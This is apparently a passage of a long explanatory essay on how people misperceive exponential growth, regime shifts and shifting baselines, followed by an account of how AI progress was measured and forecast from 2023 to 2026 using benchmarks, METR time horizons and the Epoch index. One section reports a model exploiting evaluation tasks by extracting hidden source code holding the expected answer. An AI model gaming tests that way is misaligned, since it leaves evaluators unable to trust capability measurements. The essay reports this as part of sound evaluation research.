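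The survey tests whether extending a curve would have predicted later progress, not whether people at the time understood what was happening. Most of them had never seen the curves, which the researchers assembled long afterwards. For superconductors, better understanding would not have helped, because physicists thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 degrees from absolute zero. Anyone who tracked the right components could have foreseen other jumps. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to cross it.

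Intercontinental missiles were even more predictable. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start out at roughly 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. The fastest aeroplane crossing in AI Impacts' data for 1945 averaged 288 knots. An engineer who saw that rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked out that the first rocket to cross the Atlantic would break the speed record by an enormous margin. Someone who plotted only the record would have had no warning before the Soviet Union's first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957.

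## Experiments on how people perceive change

An engineer who plots the right components of a technology still has to judge where the curve is going. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s, mostly with students and online volunteers. The experimenter usually knows the correct answer and can measure how far people's answers are from it, which is an advantage over studying archives and old forecasts.

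### Growth that looks slow until it is nearly over

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the series gives about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave an answer below half that.

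The errors followed a pattern. If the true multiplier at each step is e<sup>b</sup>, people answered as though it were

α·e<sup>βb</sup>

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In the pollution series *b* is 1. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, the multiplier shrinks from 2.72 to 1.22, and the forecast from 22,000 to about 400. People therefore seemed to apply a constant rate of growth, as they should, but one that was far too low. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, found that a longer series did not help.

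A low answer to this question may be a reasonable forecast, because pollution cannot multiply by 2.7 every year for long. Von Foerster's population equation went wrong because growth did not continue as before. A fairer test must make clear that the growth continues. In *The Pond-and-Duckweed Problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers did this and also removed the numbers. People watched a pond fill with duckweed and predicted how long it would take to cover the surface. They still underestimated the growth.

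Suppose the weed doubles every day and fills the pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29, a quarter on day 28 and 1/128, or 0.8%, on day 23. The last column below gives the forecast of someone who assumes that the weed will add the same area each day as it did in the past day.

| Day | Share of pond covered | Days actually left | Days left at the past day's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.8% | 7 | 254 |
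| 26 | 6.25% | 4 | 30 |
| 28 | 25% | 2 | 6 |
| 29 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

On day 23, this person estimates that more than eight months remain. Three days later, the same method gives an estimate of one month. A drop of 224 days in three days strongly suggests that the method is wrong, but by then only four days remain.

People estimate exponential growth better when it is presented as a shrinking quantity. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that decreasing series greatly reduced the error, and about a quarter of the people who saw them as numbers gave the correct answer. In the pond example, one could report how many times larger the pond is than the weed. From day 23 that series runs 128, 64, 32, 16, and it is much easier to see that the ratio will soon reach 1, when the weed covers the pond.

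Graphs can help in a similar way. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, so their errors with exponential curves don't come from a general difficulty with reading graphs. A logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height, turns an exponential curve into a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) describes an experiment with 122 people during the COVID pandemic. Participants underestimated growth most on ordinary scales late in an epidemic, while some forecasts from logarithmic scales came close to the target.

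On a logarithmic scale, though, the weed's last day, when it spreads from half the pond to all of it, looks no more important than the day it grew from 0.4% to 0.8%. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that either kind of scale can mislead people when it does not suit the question. A short lesson in reading the scales helped participants, especially those with more mathematical training.

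### Correcting guesses about the coronavirus

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020 for the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Americans had a strong personal reason to follow the exponential growth in cases at the time. The figures had been in the news, and participants did not have to predict whether growth would continue. Their average answers still rose almost in a straight line. They put the first three days too high and the last two too low, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The error was larger among conservatives than liberals.

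In the second study, half of the participants first read that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve than the other half's, though still not exact, and they supported social distancing more. In the third study, everyone received the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Some estimated it directly, while others first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Those who estimated in steps gave final estimates 173% higher and also supported distancing more.

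The changes in opinion are less certain than the changes in the estimates. The *p*-values for opinion were 0.019 and 0.024, so if the corrections had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 2% of experiments.

Both corrections taught people arithmetic, which did not necessarily improve their forecasts. Cases that double every three days increase 32-fold in fifteen days. Known US cases passed 100,000 on 27 March and 500,000 about two weeks later. That increase was only fivefold, partly because people had begun to stay at home. Someone who did not understand doubling may therefore have made a more accurate forecast by luck.

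Earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct. It persisted when they paid people for accurate answers, and among people with more mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues suspect that the virus was different because it was frightening and constantly in the news. They also mention an older study of Israel in the early 1980s, when prices were rising extremely fast. It suggested that living with such growth made the bias easier to correct. This gives some hope that people could learn to follow a transformation while it is happening, but the evidence is thin.

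People also underestimate how much slowing growth helps. In an experiment described in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), participants estimated the number of cases under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and the number avoided by slowing the disease. The third number should equal the first minus the second. Among those who answered the question about avoided cases first, 66% in one version and 76% in another gave a number smaller than their other two estimates implied. In the pond, if somebody slowed the weed on day 23 to doubling every two days, it would cover only about 9% of the surface on day 30.

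### Telling a real shift from noise

People in these tasks know that something is growing and have to judge how fast, but outside them people often do not know whether anything has changed at all. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives two examples from business. In the late 1970s Schwinn, then the leading American bicycle maker, dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the market as a result. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers investing in X-ray manufacturing and moved its own resources in the same direction, but the expected shift never came. Such examples are easy to pick with hindsight, so Massey and Wu built a laboratory version of the problem.

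A computer draws from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there is a fixed chance that it switches permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants estimate the probability that the switch has happened. They know the mix of colours in both urns and the chance of a switch, so probability theory gives a single correct answer.

Suppose the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 5% before each draw. The first two balls are both blue. There are three ways this could have happened:

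- the computer switched before the first ball: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180
- it switched before the second ball: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114
- it has not switched: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.1444

The probability of a switch is therefore 0.0294 / 0.1738, or about 17%. If the urns were instead 90% red and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch were 10%, the probability of a switch after two blue balls would be 92%. Someone who answered 60% in both situations would react far too much in the first and far too little in the second.

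Massey and Wu expected roughly this pattern because of what they call system neglect, in which people attend mainly to the signals they see and too little to how reliable the signals are or how often the system changes. They predicted that overreaction would be most common where signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreaction where signals are clear and change is frequent. They did not predict whether people would react too much or too little overall, only how reactions would differ between these conditions.

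Their first experiment, with 40 participants at the University of Chicago, gives only mixed support. People reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations of urns and switching chances. With the clearest signals and most frequent changes, a blue ball raised their estimate by 12 percentage points when it should have raised it by 23. With the noisiest signals and rarest changes, the estimate rose by 2 points when it should have risen by about 6. The shortfall in points was larger in the first case, as the theory predicts. But people made about half of the correct change with clear signals and only two-fifths of it with noisy ones. A statistical model fitted to all the answers supported the theory more clearly.

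The second experiment was a better test because Massey and Wu chose sequences for which very different evidence led to nearly the same correct answer. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones, from a noisy system that rarely changes, give a 41% probability of a switch. So does a mixed sequence ending in a red ball, from a system with clearer signals and more frequent changes. The 32 undergraduates rated a switch as more likely in cases like the first, where the sequence looked dramatic, and 29 of them mostly followed the predicted pattern.

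In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. In the noisiest and most stable system, they first bet on blue when the chance of a switch, given the evidence, was only about 11%. In the clearest and least stable system, they waited until it was about 90%.

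Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, repeated the task with 240 participants, each of whom stayed with one system for 20 rounds. After every round the computer showed whether and when the switch had happened. The same pattern appeared, and by the last rounds it had weakened but not disappeared. Average earnings rose only from 84% to 87% of what a perfect reasoner would have made. People clearly improved in some of the 12 systems and learned almost nothing in others, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was. Li and colleagues also cite Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), who found system neglect in an experiment where both the signals and the changes were continuous.

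These results suggest that people whose habits come from a stable world could be slow to respond if changes became both frequent and obvious, because they would still treat each clear signal as a possible fluke. The experiments may overstate people's abilities, since real observers have to work out for themselves how often the world changes. But participants might have done better with more than a few minutes on each system and more money at stake. Economists watching productivity reacted slowly with good reason, because their data were noisy and shifts were rare.

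### Baselines that move

Whether something looks unusual depends on what people compare it with, and the comparison can change without anyone noticing. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem among scientists and called it the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured decline from there, so a very large decline over a century could look like several modest ones.

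Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how quickly people's idea of normal weather changes. They analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and compared the number that mentioned weather with local temperatures. People posted more about weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. But in counties where the same cold conditions had returned for more than five years in a row, people no longer posted more about the cold. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of the previous two to eight years, especially two to four years back. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

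This study was observational, not experimental. Moore and colleagues controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties. People also cannot choose their local temperature anomalies, unlike their news. News organisations wrote less than 5% of a sample of the posts, but news coverage could still have influenced what other people posted.

People still minded extreme temperatures after they had gotten used to them. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather, and found that extreme temperatures made it more negative even after five to ten years of exposure. They then applied their moving baseline to climate projections that assumed very high emissions. In those projections, the country becomes much hotter over the century, but about a quarter of years are still cooler than people have come to expect.

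The study measured what people found worth mentioning, so it does not show that they were unable to notice the warming. Someone who no longer posts about hot summers may still know that summers used to be cooler. But the surprise fades, and surprise is often what prompts people to check the records. Altman described a similar adjustment when he observed that users soon stopped being amazed by AI.

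### A lake that freezes or does not

Gradual change may go unnoticed partly because no single year stands out, so a display that sorts years into two kinds might make it easier to see. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this idea with 799 people. Participants read about an imaginary town known for ice skating on its lake. Some then saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired each temperature graph with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend.

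People who saw the freezing record gave the impact of climate change an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures. The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, is noticeable, but the two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal. The people who saw the freezing record also thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen temperatures. The effect on perceived impact also appeared in a replication with 440 people, in a version with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and in an experiment with 247 people that used real records.

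A further experiment with 398 people suggests a reason. When asked whether the data contained a point of marked change, 73% of those who saw freezing records said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither contained one, because the researchers had generated both with a steady trend. People who thought they saw a break also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues then programmed an ideal statistical detector to look for a break, and its estimates were also more concentrated on particular years in the freezing records. The detector was set up to locate a single break, not to test whether one existed, so its agreement with people does not show that seeing a break was reasonable.

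Part of the difference may be justified. A town that depends on skating for income is harmed when its lake doesn't freeze, while a reader of the temperature graph has to work out what two degrees would do to the ice. The lake display made the importance of the change easier to see, but it also led more people to describe a gradual change as sudden. People who look for the cause of a sudden change will probably find one, even if the change was gradual.

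Another limitation of threshold displays is that they give good warning only if the chosen threshold is close to present conditions. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below a certain threshold, and that temperature varies from year to year around a slowly rising long-term average. As the long-term average moves from one standard deviation below the threshold to one above it, the lake goes from freezing in about five years out of six to one year out of six, which is a striking change. But if the long-term average starts five standard deviations below the threshold, the lake freezes practically every year, and the record looks the same for decades while the winters get steadily warmer.

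### Thinking one understands

People also overestimate how well they can explain how things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked 16 graduate students to rate how well they understood various devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested their understanding of the critical steps. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They also found it with undergraduates and with natural phenomena such as tides, but found little or none for geographical facts, recipes or the plots of films.

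Someone who tries to recall how to bake biscuits soon finds out whether they can. But people who see a key go into a lock and the bolt move mistake this for knowing what happens in between. This illusion of understanding was largest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones.

Later researchers found the same effect for public policy. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications of an earlier study, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. After trying to explain how a policy would work, people again said they understood it less well than they had thought. The earlier study had also found that their political views became more moderate, but that result did not replicate. People who discover that they cannot explain something may therefore become less confident in their understanding without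 changing much else.

A survey that asks people whether they understand a transformation therefore mainly measures how familiar it feels. Users of a new technology can see what goes in and what comes out, as with the lock, so their confidence could grow quickly while their ability to explain it hardly improves. Written explanations are much better evidence. Patrick Colquhoun's short account of British manufacturing in 1814 is valuable because he named causes that historians can check, whereas a diary entry saying he understood the matter would have been worth very little.

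People can be equally wrong about whether they need help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) let participants pay for help with the arithmetic in exponential growth tasks. The amount participants would pay had little relation to how much the help improved their answers. People who most consistently treat exponential growth as linear would have little reason to seek help, since research that Lammers and colleagues cite found them particularly confident in their forecasts.

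### What institutions can do with instruments

Exponential growth bias is the finding that applies least to institutions such as central banks and public health agencies, because they do not have to extend a curve by eye. Anyone with a calculator can avoid the bias once they have written down the growth rate. The conditions that helped individuals are also fairly easy for an institution to arrange. It can report doubling times, plot data on both linear and logarithmic scales, check its past estimates against what happened, and keep old records so that nobody has to rely on memory for what used to be normal.

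But someone still has to choose the baseline. The World Meteorological Organization defines normal weather by 30-year averages, which it updates every ten years. The updates help a farmer decide what to plant, but they make recent warming look smaller, so the organization also keeps the 1961–1990 average as a fixed reference for long-term change. An agency that published only the updated average would also have a shifting baseline, though it would shift much more slowly than that of Twitter users.

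Factories have used control charts for about a century to detect changes in noisy measurements. Engineers plot regular measurements of a product and investigate when one falls more than three standard deviations from the usual average. If nothing has changed and the measurements follow a bell curve, about one in 370 causes a false alarm. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, detecting the shift takes about 44 measurements, which is less than two days of hourly measurements but 44 years of annual ones. Other rules would catch a small shift sooner, but they usually produce more false alarms or take more work, and none can make up for having very little data.

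Instruments are therefore most useful where somebody can measure often and already knows what to measure. The experimenters had always decided what to measure in advance. They chose the pond, the urns and the lake, and participants in the urn experiments knew there were only two urns and that the switch went in one direction. A government facing an unfamiliar technology has no such list of possibilities. Its officials may also have reasons to prefer one answer. Massey and Wu suggest that a shopkeeper with expensive premises might be slower than an online rival to decide that shopping had changed permanently.

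## How well AI progress has been measured and forecast since 2023

People tracking AI after 2023 had to choose what to measure while the technology was changing. They usually chose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why benchmarks make poor long-term measures. Models get nearly full marks soon after a benchmark appears, somebody writes a harder one, and scores on the two aren't comparable. Forecasters could not say how the models of 2027 would score, because nobody had yet written tests hard enough for them.

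In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, which contained the benchmark's hardest mathematics problems. The best model then solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models and stronger ones. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, since Epoch had corrected many errors and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, but these corrections cannot explain such a large increase.

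The benchmark lasted fourteen months, and models are again scoring low on its replacements. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November on which the best model scored 12%. Models will always appear to fail most of the questions if one follows only the newest benchmarks, and to make no progress if one follows an old one.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a measure that could cover many generations of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length means the time a skilled human needs, so it describes how hard a task is, though people often misread the time horizon as how long a model can work alone.

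METR first pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only experts' estimates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff then run each model six times on each task and fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

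where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR initially estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. These figures make *k* about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 64% chance of completing a task half as long as its 50% horizon and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If the curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

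The 50% figure is also an average over quite different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

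### Running out of hard tasks

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly all of them, the fitted curve falls to a 50% success rate only beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a few results.

In January 2026 METR (2026) added longer tasks to its test and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time was 196 days since 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but 89 days for models released since 2024 (about 17-fold). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three hours because the test had changed, although most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

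The enlarged set of tasks did not last long either. METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated" in a progress report the next month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The journalist Timothy Lee concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody knew whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

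In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons by up to about a quarter. The mistake was in the regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. With time horizons doubling every four months, the error was equivalent to less than six weeks of progress, so it mattered much less than the shortage of long tasks.

In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours" and began warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

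The next difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
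| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best available judgement, but the past trend is weak evidence of whether the trend has changed.

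METR published a new version in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

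Models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Joining many tests into one index

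The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to avoid the ceiling of any single one. Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Because different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can rank a model that scores 60% on a hard benchmark above one that scores 95% on an easy one. Exam boards use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers.

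GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch finds that the leading score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and has since gained about 14 or 15 points a year. In an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its researchers found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which they attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The public record therefore suggests that progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

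The technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to recent estimates based on METR's tasks. Both measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark, which makes their agreement less impressive.

The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the gaps between them, and judging whether AI progress has doubled in speed requires measuring those gaps. If one model beats another on nearly every test, it is probably better, but no test establishes that a rise from 150 to 155 is as large an advance as a rise from 125 to 130.

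### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that time horizons reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR has acknowledged most of the first objection. Its tasks have answers that software can check, rarely penalize mistakes, and do not involve interacting with anyone else. Its human testers also lack the background an employee would have, so they probably take longer.

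An error in the human completion times affects the trend less than the individual figures. If people who knew the projects needed only a tenth of the time METR recorded, every time horizon would be a tenth as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would reach any given level about 3.3 doublings later, a delay of 13 months if each doubling takes four months. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error varied with the length of the task. It might well vary, because missing background could matter more in a month-long project than in a ten-minute repair.

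Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with records of work inside AI companies. Using figures published by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that models reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, by October 2026, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The Epoch index's estimates are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October.

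OpenAI describes the same period more favourably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports, from the company's own measurements, that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeeded about twice as often on long research tasks in October as in March. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the two groups of tasks that OpenAI reports gives a rough idea of why the two descriptions differ:

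| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents had become much more likely to finish a long task, but they still failed too often on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

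Naam's conclusion that the famous charts are wrong is too strong if he means that AI inside these companies barely improved. His claim that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of an assignment they can delegate without checking is more defensible. Which success rate matters depends on how hard the work is to check. A researcher who can spot a failed attempt in a minute gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, but someone who has to redo the work to find the error gains little.

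### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies have the best view of their own research, but they choose what to publish about it. Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude, its family of models, "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it.

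In its August risk report, Anthropic nevertheless said that it did not believe its models had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it reaches that point. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion.) The report's statement is compatible with AI doing 26% of the work. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

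METR (2026) had already reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR had also found in its own research that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic then let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October. Their report, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

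Outsiders could hardly have detected the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone with data only on public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. The estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

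The finding also surprised specialists. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but attributes the investigation to her colleagues, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one. If she is right, the company either crossed it in the weeks after its August report or had misjudged its own progress.

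The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez explains that new staff, better data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted. Naam points out that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals, which can raise one company's pace without advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change.

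Readers cannot settle this dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

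Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's further reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes informal polls in which users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Even if each answer were accurate, a company whose staff write code twelve times as fast would still have to wait for experiments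 to finish.

Counts of code are easy to overinterpret for a similar reason. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple economic model to examine what this implies about research, giving a personal view that some of his colleagues reject. If a researcher spends half her time on code and needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, she could do only twice as much of each even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise would therefore have to include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

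METR has also tried a test that any company or outside group could repeat. It measures an AI's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

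This is a narrow test on a problem that people had already worked on for nearly two years, and it covers models older than those behind Anthropic's acceleration. It is still valuable because the organisation that measured the progress was not selling the models, and the result was a faster program that others can run.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Capability forecasts are easier to grade than claims about causes, and many careful ones were too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average answer was 8.6% among specialists and 2.3% among superforecasters. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results.

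In 2026, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panels was also substantially underestimating progress.

Cotra's record is useful because she wrote down her reasoning. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By 5 March METR had estimated Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged that her forecast was already much too conservative. In November, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was reported as a working week, or about the 40 hours she had given a one-in-five chance of being exceeded, although METR had changed the tasks by then. She had considered the possibility that the trend had become faster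 but gave it too little weight. Economists in the 1990s were similarly slow to raise their productivity forecasts, and they too were working with noisy data.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, made many checkable predictions. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the scenario's curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had only 25 minutes. The commenter could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear in the remaining months. No such model appeared that year, but in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces. The commenter was too quick to treat the scenario's curve as refuted, since it was only a few months too fast on this measure.

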